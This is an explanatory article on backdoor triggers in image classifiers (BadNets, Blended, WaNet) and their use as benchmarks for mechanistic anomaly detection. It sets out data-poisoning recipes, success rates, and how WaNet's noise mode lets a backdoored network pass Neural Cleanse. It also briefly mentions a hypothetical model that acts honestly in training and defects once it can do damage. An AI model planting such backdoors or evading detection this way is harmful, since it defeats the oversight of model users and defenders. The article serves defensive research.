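# Blended, warping and sample-specific invisible triggers in image backdoor benchmarks

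## What is a backdoored image classifier, and why is it used to test anomaly detectors?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier does this normally unless the picture contains a trigger, a change the attacker chose in advance, in which case it returns the label the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering some of the training images and their labels so that ordinary training produces the backdoor. Security researchers worry about this because many people download finished models or pay somebody else to train them. AI safety researchers also study backdoors because they want to detect when a model reaches an output through an abnormal internal process, and planting a backdoor lets them create such a process deliberately.

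The simplest trigger is a patch, a small visible mark in one place. Full-image triggers change pixels everywhere, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Three are common in benchmarks: Blended mixes in a faint second picture, WaNet warps the image a little, and ISSBA adds hidden noise that differs from image to image.

### One poisoned dataset

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 training images at random, paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of each, and changes all 5,000 labels to "airplane". Wu, Chen and colleagues give these settings for the patch attack in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, in the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*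 (2022). The square covers 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and the attacker doesn't need to change the training code. Because every image with the square is labelled "airplane", the network learns to associate the square with that label, which is easier than learning to recognise the objects, though it learns to do that too.

The square is the trigger and "airplane" is the target label. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, here 10%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the benchmark paper, reports 93.65% on CIFAR-10 for an unpoisoned PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer network widely used in this field, so the attacker wants the backdoored model's clean accuracy to be close to that. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered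 test images that receive the target label. If the attacker adds the square to 1,000 test photographs of frogs, ships and cats and the model labels 970 of them "airplane", the ASR is 97%. The attacker needs both clean accuracy and ASR to be high, because a customer will reject a model that does badly on ordinary pictures.

A poisoning rate of 10% is high. Wu and colleagues also tested 5%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, the last of which means 50 images. They found that a higher rate made the backdoor easier to remove under several defences, and they suggest that heavy poisoning widens the difference between clean and poisoned images. A rate of 10% is still common. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses it by default, with class 0 ("airplane") as the CIFAR-10 target.

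### BadNets, the patch baseline

The white square comes from an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in *BadNets* (2017). They first imagined an attacker who could choose the network's architecture. That attacker could build one network for the real task, another to detect the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the first network's answer whenever the second detects the trigger. But the customer usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network. They therefore asked whether ordinary training could teach the first network to detect the trigger as well.

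Gu and colleagues easily planted backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They ran 90 versions of the attack, one for every pair of true digit and target digit. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the target label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. They also tested photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. All three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

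Testing the model on held-out clean images would have caught none of this, which is why detection needs some other kind of evidence.

BadNets is the baseline for the full-image triggers, but it varies somewhat with the size of its patch. In supplementary experiments by Wu and colleagues, a larger square made the attack stronger but also easier for defences to detect. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls. Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments they had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge. BackdoorBench stamps the images and otherwise trains as usual, while WaNet again assumes an attacker who controls training. A gap between "patch" and "warp" in a results table may therefore be partly due to differences in training as well as in the trigger.

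### What the network does with the square

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The digit classifier of Gu and colleagues is small enough to walk through. It starts from the 28 by 28 brightness values of the image. The first layer slides 16 filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights, across the picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. After some averaging, a second layer runs 32 filters over those maps and so responds to combinations of simple patterns. A third layer boils everything down to 512 numbers, and the last turns these into ten probabilities, one per digit. In symbols, layer *i* computes

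a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_0 is the image, w_i and b_i are numbers that training sets, and φ is a simple bend in the function, such as replacing negative values with zero. (For the final layer φ is a function that makes the outputs sum to one.) The values a_i are the layer's activations, or its internal representation of the image. At the third layer every digit is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and digits that the network treats alike tend to lie close together.

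Gu and colleagues looked at these representations for signs of the backdoor. In the digit network, some first-layer filters appeared to recognise only the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that slides filters across its input) were active for triggered images and inactive otherwise. A plot of average activations supports this finding, but it is weak evidence that the pattern holds for every image.

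A follow-up experiment gave stronger evidence that those neurons carried much of the backdoor. The researchers multiplied the weights feeding them in the American network by 20, then retrained its final layers for Swedish signs, as a customer might. The resulting network classified 45.1% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

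Separability is how well a detector can distinguish clean inputs from triggered ones using the network's internal representations. This is trivial if one neuron fires only for the trigger. More often, the detector has to combine hundreds of activations into one suspicion score, such as the distance between an image's representation and the average representation of clean airplane images.

The standard summary of such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Suppose four clean images score 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4, and three triggered images score 1.3, 2.9 and 3.4. The triggered image at 1.3 scores higher than two of the clean ones, and the other two score higher than all four, so the detector ranks 10 of the 12 clean–triggered pairs correctly and its AUROC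 is 0.83. Random guessing has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a defender running a detector has to choose one. Even with an AUROC of 0.83, a threshold low enough to catch the triggered image at 1.3 also flags the clean images at 1.5 and 2.4, which are half of the clean images. A threshold of 2.5 raises no false alarms but misses one in three triggered images.

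### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, came to anomaly detection from a very different problem. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) opens with the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of extracting knowledge that a model has but does not report.) Normally the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there. If a robber swaps in a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model still predicts a diamond on camera, but for a different reason.

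ARC proposes finding an explanation for why the model predicts a diamond on data where nothing has gone wrong, then checking whether that explanation still covers the prediction on each new input. More formally, a function f (the model plus some property of its output) varies around its mean on a reference dataset. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from whatever explains the ordinary variation and how much comes from something new. This is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, whatever the input looks like. It should pass a bizarre photograph that the model processes in the usual way and flag an innocuous one that the model processes unusually. Ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for odd inputs, would get both wrong.

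ARC has in mind much more dangerous cases than a backdoor triggered by a white square. One is a model that answers honestly throughout training because it needs to, then stops once it can do damage.

ARC conceded that it had no adequate definition of "explanation", and Erik concedes the same about "anomalous mechanism" in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. He proposes running experiments anyway, on problems where everyone can agree on what counts as abnormal. Each problem has a model, a trusted set of inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a stream of untrusted inputs to sort. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) define the trusted set as samples on which the model is known to behave normally. Their defender gets this set and the trained weights, but no training data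 and no information about what the anomaly might be.

Backdoors are well suited to testing anomaly detectors. A poisoned CIFAR-10 model can classify an image as "airplane" because it detected wings or because it detected the trigger square, and the experimenter knows which because they added the square. ARC listed backdoor detection as its first empirical problem for this reason, and added that even a tiny model can be backdoored.

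Backdoored classifiers are an imperfect test of anomaly detectors. A triggered test image normally shows a frog or a ship, so the model's answer is wrong as well as abnormally produced, and a detector might succeed by noticing that the label doesn't match the picture. A detector couldn't rely on such a mismatch in the diamond problem. Erik also worries that poisoning explicitly trains the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without ever having practised. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent remedy for a backdoor, but it makes little sense against a model that already behaved perfectly on that data.

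ARC wanted a hard version of the game in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor. Benchmarks reverse this order, because their attacks are fixed and public and anyone building a detector can tune it against them. Good benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence than ARC was asking for.

### Three jobs called "detection"

The backdoor literature uses "detection" for three different jobs, and a success rate at one says little about the others.

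One task is to find the poisoned images in a training set. The defender has the whole dataset, including perhaps thousands of poisoned images. A typical method, activation clustering, trains a network on the suspect data, collects the representations of everything labelled "airplane" and splits them into two clusters. According to the supplement by Wu and colleagues, it then treats the smaller cluster as the poison. In the CIFAR-10 example, this rule can fail at a 10% poisoning rate, whatever the trigger's shape. The dataset has 5,000 genuine airplanes, and poisoning adds 5,000 images under the same label, so one cluster need not be noticeably smaller than the other. At a 1% rate there are only 500 poisoned images, and the rule makes sense again.

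Another task is to decide whether a finished model has a backdoor without seeing any triggered inputs. ARC calls this inspecting a model "at rest" and expects it to be very difficult. A well-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change that makes the model assign images from every class to one label, and flags the model as backdoored if a small patch is enough. BadNets roughly fits that description. It would not be surprising if the same search struggled with a trigger that covers the entire image, because the search assumes a small trigger, regardless of what the trigger does inside the network.

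The last job, and the one MAD does on a backdoored model, is to flag a triggered input at run time. The defender has the suspicious input and only needs to recognise it, which ARC expects to be "radically easier" than judging the model without such an input. Erik argues that this may also be enough, since someone who can stop every triggered input has no pressing need to know what the trigger is. The original *BackdoorBench* paper (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorted defences into those that act before, during and after training. Only the 2024 version added a category for inference, when the model is in use.

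A patch trigger is relatively easy to detect at run time. The square always sits in the same corner, so a few filters can pick it up, and Gu and colleagues could identify the neurons responsible for the result. A full-image trigger isn't confined to one spot. It must still change the network's internal representation of the image, because the label depends on the last hidden layer. A triggered frog classified as "airplane" must have a representation on the airplane side of the decision boundary, but that representation need not be far from those of real airplanes, and many detectors measure that distance.

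Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that static patches and stealthy distributed triggers follow different internal logic, at least in vision transformers, networks that cut an image into tiles. This difference does not show whether a distributed trigger leaves a weaker internal trace than a patch.

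## How does a full-image blended trigger work?

Blended is the simplest full-image trigger. It mixes one faint picture into every photograph, like a watermark. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as Blended Injection in the same year as BadNets. The paper's attacker is much weaker than the one in BadNets. He knows nothing about the model or the training data and can only slip some images into the training set, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team could. His colleagues may look at those images, so he wants a trigger they won't notice.

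### The blending formula

The triggered image x′ is a weighted average of the original image x and a pattern k of the same size:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The weight α is the opacity, a number between 0 and 1. The formula applies separately to every colour value in the image. If a value is 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern, an opacity of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. An opacity of 0 leaves the photograph unchanged, and an opacity of 1 replaces it with the pattern.

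Rearranging gives x′ = x + α(k − x), so each pixel value changes in proportion to its difference from the pattern, and values that already match the pattern stay the same. But every triggered image still contains the same term, α·k, added to a slightly dimmed photograph.

Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 255. They drew the noise once and blended it into every image, so it is a fixed pattern, like the cartoon. At an opacity of 0.2, the cartoon is clearly visible as a watermark, while the noise is still hard to see.

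The attacker can use one opacity for the poisoned training images and another for the images he later wants misclassified. A low opacity suits the training images because somebody may inspect them. At test time he may prefer a higher one, because Chen and colleagues found that attack success rises with test opacity. Later experiments often use the same opacity for both. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the now common setting, 0.8 of the image plus 0.2 of the pattern, though the pattern still varies between benchmarks. It also describes a newer attack, Adaptive-Blend, in which the trigger again differs between training and test time. The attacker cuts the trigger into 16 pieces, then uses half of them in training and all of them at test time.

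### The face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on YouTube Aligned Face, a dataset of faces cropped from videos. They dropped people with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The victim model was DeepID, a 9-layer convolutional network that they trained from scratch on images of 47 by 55 pixels. They blended the pattern into some spare face images, labelled them all as one randomly chosen person, and added them to the training set. To measure attack success, they blended the pattern into every benign face image and counted how many the model assigned to that person with a probability above 0.85. This measure is stricter than the usual attack success rate, which has no confidence threshold.

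| Pattern | Training opacity | Test opacity | 115 poisoned images | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 48.03% | 92.96% | 94.01% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 91.79% | 99.89% | 99.92% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 24.20% | 58.67% | 83.69% | 94.19% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.2 | 75.44% | 95.70% | 99.61% | 99.99% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.38% | 8.69% | 27.96% | 44.90% |
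| Noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 38.48% | 53.77% | 85.92% | 95.63% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.5 | 68.88% | 96.74% | 99.87% | 100% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.83% | 5.06% | 6.80% | 14.17% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 74.70% | 75.02% | 93.15% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 100% |

In the best-known result, 115 poisoned images are enough for an attack success rate above 80%. They make up about 0.02% of the dataset, but they all carry the same label. Each person in the dataset has about 470 images on average, so the poisoned images would make up roughly a fifth of those labeled as an average target.

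Only two settings pass 80% with 115 poisoned images, and both use a much stronger pattern at test time than in training. The training opacity of 0.02 changes a colour value by at most 5 on the 0–255 scale, so the trigger is close to invisible. It is visible at test time, when the cartoon needs an opacity of 0.2 and the noise needs 0.5. The attack also works with a faint trigger at both stages, but it needs more poisoned images. With the noise at 0.2 in both training and testing, 115 images give 53.74%, and it takes 1,154 to pass 90%.

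The backdoor was specific to its pattern. Other patterns never produced the target label, even without the confidence threshold, while the correct pattern shown without a face always did. An unpoisoned model was 97.83% accurate on ordinary faces. Accuracy stayed above 97% in every setting with up to 577 poisoned images and fell to 95.59% in the worst case, which used 1,154.

One oddity in the table is that a stronger training trigger sometimes makes a weaker attack. With noise at a test opacity of 0.1, training at 0.1 beats training at 0.2 for every number of poisoned images, and by a wide margin at 1,154. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, offer a theory that may explain this. They hold the test trigger fixed and vary the strength s of the training trigger. For a linear classifier with squared loss, the learned weights line up with the trigger direction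 by approximately

h(s) = A·s / (B + C·s²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. This rises from zero, peaks at s = √(B/C) and then falls. A very faint training trigger leaves too little to learn from. With a very strong one, even a small weight on the trigger is enough to classify the poisoned images, so training never makes that weight large, and a weaker trigger at test time doesn't move the output enough.

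Flynn and colleagues also saw the peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, but with a 2 by 2 corner patch instead of a blend. Chen and colleagues give one figure per setting without error bars, and neither training opacity consistently gives the higher figure in their Hello Kitty rows. The theory fits the noise rows fairly well, but knowing whether it explains them would take repeated runs.

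### A patch and a blend of the same size

Suppose an attacker has a uniform mid-grey image of 32 by 32 pixels. It has 3,072 colour values (three for each of the 1,024 pixels), all equal to 127.5. Adding a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels raises 27 of them to 255. Suppose the attacker instead blends in a pattern that differs from the image by 60 at every value, close to the average for uniform random noise. At an opacity of 0.2, this changes every value by 12.

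| | White 3×3 patch | Blend at opacity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 27 | 3,072 |
| Change to each | 127.5 | 12 |
| Euclidean distance from the original | 662.5 | 665.1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 3,442.5 | 36,864 |

Whether a blended trigger counts as "small" depends on the measure. The two triggers are the same size by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, although no single value in the blend stands out. By the plain sum of changes, the blend is more than ten times larger.

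*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to prefer the Euclidean one. It studies triggers that add the same change to every input. It proves bounds on the poisoned model's error and finds that success depends on the poisoning rate, the distribution of the clean data, and the trigger's Euclidean size and direction. The best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger along it works however small it is, because nothing in the clean data can be confused with it.

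This theory helps explain how an imperceptible trigger can work, but it doesn't settle which pattern is best. On DeepID, with 115 images and a test opacity of 0.2, the cartoon did better than the noise despite a far lower training opacity. The theory would seem to favour the noise, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar and pixel-level noise changes an image in ways that photographs rarely vary. Chen and colleagues then attacked VGG-Face, a 38-layer network whose first 37 layers came from clean pretraining, so that only the last layer learned from poisoned data. There the noise needed 11 poisoned images for 99.86% success (training opacity 0.2, test opacity 0.5), and the cartoon needed 1,154 for 92.70% (training opacity 0.05, test opacity 0.2). The opacities differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a trigger's success depends on the features a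 network already has as well as on the pixels.

### Why a network can learn something so faint

A full-image blended trigger changes thousands of colour values, and a network can learn it because these changes all shift the image toward the same pattern. A change of 12 in a single value gives the network almost no information, because ordinary differences between photographs hide it.

*Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) works this out for a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input value by a weight, sums the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The trigger is a fixed random pattern that adds m to some values and subtracts m from the others. It is slightly simpler than a blend because it is added without dimming the image. If the perceptron has a weight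 of +1 wherever the pattern adds and −1 wherever it subtracts, the weighted values of a clean image mostly cancel, but the trigger adds an extra m to the total for every value in the image.

With m = 12 and 3,072 values, the trigger adds 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 to the total. If clean values are spread evenly between 0 and 255, a clean image's total typically differs from zero by about √3,072 × 147, or 8,160, where 147 is the root-mean-square size of one value. The trigger's contribution is about 4.5 times that, so a threshold halfway between the average clean and triggered totals classifies about 98.8% of images correctly. In a single value, the trigger adds 12, compared with a root-mean-square size of 147.

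In general, the signal grows in proportion to the number of values M, while the background variation grows only with √M. The amplitude needed for a given success rate therefore shrinks as 1/√M. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same perceptron would need one-seventh of the amplitude, or less than 2 on the 0–255 scale.

This shows that the information is present, but the perceptron's weights were picked by hand, and a convolutional network has to learn the pattern through training. Each poisoned photograph shifts the weights partly towards its own contents and partly towards the pattern. The contents differ between photographs, so their effects tend to cancel, while the shift towards the pattern recurs. Early filters can pick up fragments of the pattern, and later layers combine the fragments from across the image.

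Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 5% poisoning and an amplitude of only 4. Five different random patterns each achieved an attack success rate between 95.3% and 97.6%. To help the pattern survive blurring and flipping, they made each random element 4×4 pixels and mirrored the pattern left to right. The larger elements make it coarser than the noise Chen and colleagues used.

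The pattern can only get so faint before the attack weakens sharply. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a neuron can learn which direction in the input to respond to. When the poisoning rate is small, the poison creates a trigger detector whose weight grows with the square of the displacement the trigger causes. The detector's effect on a triggered input grows with the fourth power of the displacement, so halving the displacement in both training and test divides the effect by 16. For real networks, *A4O* (2025) reports that attack success falls sharply once a blended trigger becomes very weak, and *BaDExpert* (2023) found a rapid fall on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned at an opacity of 0.2 and then used a lower opacity at test time.

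### Faint, spread out and sample-specific

Papers often call Blended, WaNet and ISSBA triggers "invisible", a word that conflates three separate properties. A trigger can be faint (it changes each pixel value only slightly), spread over the whole image, and sample-specific (its pattern differs from image to image). The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), for instance, lists both blending and sample-specific generation as ways of improving "perceptual stealth", although blending in a fixed picture does not make a trigger sample-specific.

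Chen and colleagues' glasses attack shows that a blended trigger can be faint without covering the whole image. Blended alters the entire image, which is impractical for somebody standing in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also applied the blending formula only to the pixels that a pair of glasses would cover. The attacker blends the glasses into training images at an opacity of 0.2, then wears them at full opacity. With 57 poisoned images, medium or large purple sunglasses gave more than 90% success, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they covered more of the face.

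A trigger can also be spread out without being faint. In *TrojanZoo* (2020), an earlier benchmark, most attacks succeeded more often when nine trigger pixels were scattered at random positions instead of placed in a block, and the exceptions already had success rates close to the maximum. A sample-specific trigger doesn't have to be faint either. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) proposes a plainly visible one.

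Blended mixes the same pattern k faintly into the whole of every photograph, so it isn't sample-specific. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) classes it as "global" and "static". The pixel changes, α(k − x), still vary a little because they depend on the photograph x. Averaging a few thousand triggered photographs would blur the faces or frogs into a smooth background and reveal Hello Kitty.

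## How does WaNet turn a slight warp into a trigger?

WaNet (short for "warping-based poisoned networks") bends every triggered photograph very slightly, always in the same way, instead of adding another picture to it as Blended does. Nguyen and Tran (2021) train the network to give the attacker's label when it detects this bend. They argue that people are good at spotting something that doesn't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small changes of shape, which networks detect very well.

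The attacker, who controls training, picks one warp in advance and uses it for every triggered image, both in training and afterwards.

A slight rotation would not work as a trigger because people often tilt their cameras, so a rotated image of a frog could be identical to a clean photograph. Nguyen and Tran therefore chose an elastic warp, which stretches some parts of the image and squeezes others, as if the photograph were on a rubber sheet.

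### Building the warp

A warp assigns two numbers to each pixel, a horizontal and a vertical displacement. A CIFAR-10 image needs 2,048 of them. Drawing them all independently would scramble the fine detail, so Nguyen and Tran draw a few and fill in the rest smoothly:

1. Lay a k × k grid of control points over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each. They use k = 4, which gives 16 points and 32 numbers.
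2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value. Their average size is now exactly 1, so an unlucky draw can't make the warp too weak.
3. Multiply by the strength s, which they set to 0.5.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which runs smooth curves through the control points.
5. Clip the result so that no displacement points outside the image.

In symbols, with R for the random numbers,

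P = s · R / mean(|R|)

M = clip(upsample(P))

The triggered image is x′ = W(x, M), where W resamples the original image x. For each pixel of the new image, M gives the place in the original from which to read the colour. That place usually lies between pixels, so W takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation).

### How far do the pixels move?

The unit of s is not entirely clear from the paper. Nguyen and Tran write that they add M to a grid of sampling positions and then rescale the sum to the range from −1 to 1 that the neural-network library PyTorch expects. This suggests that M is in pixels and that s = 0.5 moves the control points by half a pixel on average along each axis.

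Later code suggests an average displacement about half that size. *FeatureRE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) is a backdoor defence whose repository links to the official WaNet release and includes its own WaNet training script. The script divides s times the enlarged grid by the image height, then adds the result to positions that already run from −1 to 1. The 32 pixel centres span this distance of 2 in 31 steps, so one pixel is 2/31, or about 0.065. The average displacement at a control point is 0.5/32, or about 0.016, which is 0.24 pixels.

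Suppose one of the random numbers is 0.6 and the mean absolute value of all 32 is 0.48. Dividing gives 1.25, and multiplying by s gives 0.625. The script then divides this by 32, which corresponds to a displacement of 0.30 pixels. The largest displacements are usually about twice the average, or just under half a pixel. Because of interpolation, the typical displacement is a little smaller between control points than at the points themselves.

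For an image of height H, the average displacement at the control points is s(H − 1)/(2H) pixels, which is just under s/2. In this script, s is therefore roughly the average displacement in half-pixels. Image size barely affects this displacement, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, the same setting still moves the control points by an average of about a quarter of a pixel. Relative to the width of the picture, that is only a seventh as far as on a 32-pixel-wide image.

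The script is from a later project, so it's weaker evidence about the 2021 experiments than about the models in *FeatureRE*. The average displacement is well below one pixel under either interpretation.

### One warp, different pixel changes

If a pixel takes its colour from a point 0.3 pixels to its right, its new value is 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times its right-hand neighbour's. In clear sky, where both values are 200, the pixel stays at 200. At the edge of a dark wing, where the pixel is 50 and its neighbour is 200, the new value is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 = 95, a change of 45.

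For small displacements, the change at each pixel is roughly

x′ − x ≈ u · g_h + v · g_v

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical displacements at that pixel, and g_h and g_v measure how steeply the brightness rises in those two directions. The warp fixes u and v once and for all, but the photograph determines g_h and g_v. The changes therefore trace the outlines of whatever is in the picture, a frog in one image and a ship in another.

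WaNet's trigger adds no content, in the sense that every value in the triggered image is an average of nearby values from the original. Warping a uniformly grey image would leave it unchanged, so it would contain no trigger. A white patch or a blended cartoon would still alter that image.

Averaging triggered photographs would expose a blended pattern such as Hello Kitty, but it doesn't help a defender much against WaNet. Resampling is linear, so averaging the warped photographs gives the same result as warping the average of the originals. The average of thousands of photographs is a smooth blur with hardly any edges, so warping it changes very little.

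WaNet falls between fixed and sample-specific triggers. The attacker applies one fixed warp, but the resulting pixel changes differ from image to image, so a defender could not reproduce the warp's effect by adding a single pattern to every photograph.

Detecting the warp is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because the network never receives the original photograph for comparison. It could use sharpness as a clue, since averaging neighbouring pixels blurs the image slightly. A shift of 0.24 pixels along both axes removes over a third of the amplitude of pure pixel-to-pixel noise, but much less of the coarser detail that makes up most of a photograph. The image stays sharp where the displacement is close to zero, so a triggered photograph has a faint pattern of sharper and softer regions that is much the same whatever the photograph shows. A network might learn this pattern, or just that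 triggered images tend to be blurrier.

### The three training modes

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks the usual way, on clean and triggered images. They got high clean accuracy and attack success, but concluded that the networks had "cheated" by learning pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. So they added a third kind of training image, which they call noise mode, to teach the network that a warp different from the attacker's should not change the label.

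| Mode | Share of images | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | Unchanged | Correct |
| Attack | 10% | Warped by M | Attacker's |
| Noise | 20% | Warped by M plus random displacements | Correct |

Each noise image uses the attacker's own warp M, rather than a completely new one, with a separate random displacement added at every pixel. Nguyen and Tran found that this made training more effective. Their formula draws the displacements uniformly between −1 and 1, but they call them Gaussian in the sentence below it. Gaussian noise is usually small but occasionally very large, while uniform noise has a hard limit.

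The script in *FeatureRE* follows the formula. It draws uniform noise and divides it by the image height, so each pixel moves by up to 0.48 pixels along each axis and by 0.24 on average. The attacker's warp has the same average displacement at its control points, but it moves neighbouring pixels almost together, while the noise moves each pixel independently.

The script also builds its poisoned images during training. With its default batch of 128 images, it warps 12 for the attack, gives 24 the noisy warp and leaves 92 unchanged. It shuffles the dataset before every pass, so an image that carries the trigger in one pass may be clean in the next. WaNet trained this way therefore has no fixed set of poisoned images for a defender to find, unlike the patch example, where the attacker poisoned 5,000 particular images. BackdoorBench's *attack.Wanet* also modifies images during training and sets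 the poisoning rate per batch.

### What happened without noise mode

In an ablation, Nguyen and Tran compare networks trained with and without noise mode. They report similar clean accuracy and attack success for both, but different results from Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that pushes every image into one class.

On CIFAR-10, where the target class was "airplane", the pattern Neural Cleanse produced for an unpoisoned network was shaped like an airplane and large enough to overwrite whatever was in the photograph. This is expected if the only way to get the label "airplane" is to draw one. For the poisoned network trained without noise mode, Neural Cleanse produced a few scattered points, a pattern so much smaller than normal that it flagged the network. With noise mode, the pattern again looked like the unpoisoned network's, and the network passed.

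They found the same contrast on MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and again on all three datasets with a different target class. They left out the patterns for CelebA (celebrity faces) because even the unpoisoned network gave patterns too small and sparse to interpret.

The scattered points are good evidence that the first networks hadn't learned the warp. Changing a few pixels doesn't warp an image, yet it was enough to produce the attacker's label. Noise mode plausibly works because its images are also resampled but keep their correct labels. A network that assigned "airplane" to any image with signs of resampling would mislabel most of the noise-mode images, which make up 20% of the training set.

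The evidence that noise mode makes the network learn the attacker's particular warp is weaker. Passing Neural Cleanse means that the search found no unusually small pattern, and a network could pass while responding to something other than the exact warp. Neural Cleanse is also unstable, and its score may vary from run to run, according to the README of *WaNet*, VinAI Research's official code release. The large change in the patterns, repeated across datasets, is more convincing than any small difference in scores.

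The noise images also don't require the network to tell the attacker's warp from other smooth, elastic warps, because each one contains the attacker's warp plus jitter. The network could satisfy all three modes by assigning the target label to any image with an elastic warp and no jitter. Random rotations during training give it some practice with smoothly distorted images that keep their correct labels, but a rotation is quite different from an elastic warp. A direct test would be to train a network on one warp and then try many new, randomly drawn smooth warps on it.

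Nguyen and Tran also varied the strength s and the grid size k on CIFAR-10. When either was small, the attack succeeded less often, while accuracy on clean and noise images stayed about the same. The network can't easily distinguish a very weakly warped frog from an ordinary one, and ordinary frogs outnumber those labelled "airplane", so the "airplane" labels act like labelling mistakes in training. As s or k grew, attack success rose and then levelled off near 100%. The warp remained almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75, and the chosen values, k = 4 and s = 0.5, are within both limits.

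### How well the attack works

Nguyen and Tran tested two versions of the attack. In the all-to-one version, every triggered image should get the same label. In the all-to-all version, each label moves up by one, so on CIFAR-10 a warped frog should be labeled a horse, and a warped truck, the last class, should be labeled an airplane, the first. The noise column gives accuracy on images with the jittered warp, where the correct answer is the true class.

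| Dataset | Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with noise warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-all | 94.43% | 93.36% | 91.47% |
| MNIST | All-to-one | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| MNIST | All-to-all | 99.44% | 95.90% | 94.34% |
| GTSRB | All-to-one | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| GTSRB | All-to-all | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.96% |
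| CelebA | All-to-one | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |
| CelebA | All-to-all | 78.73% | 78.58% | 76.12% |

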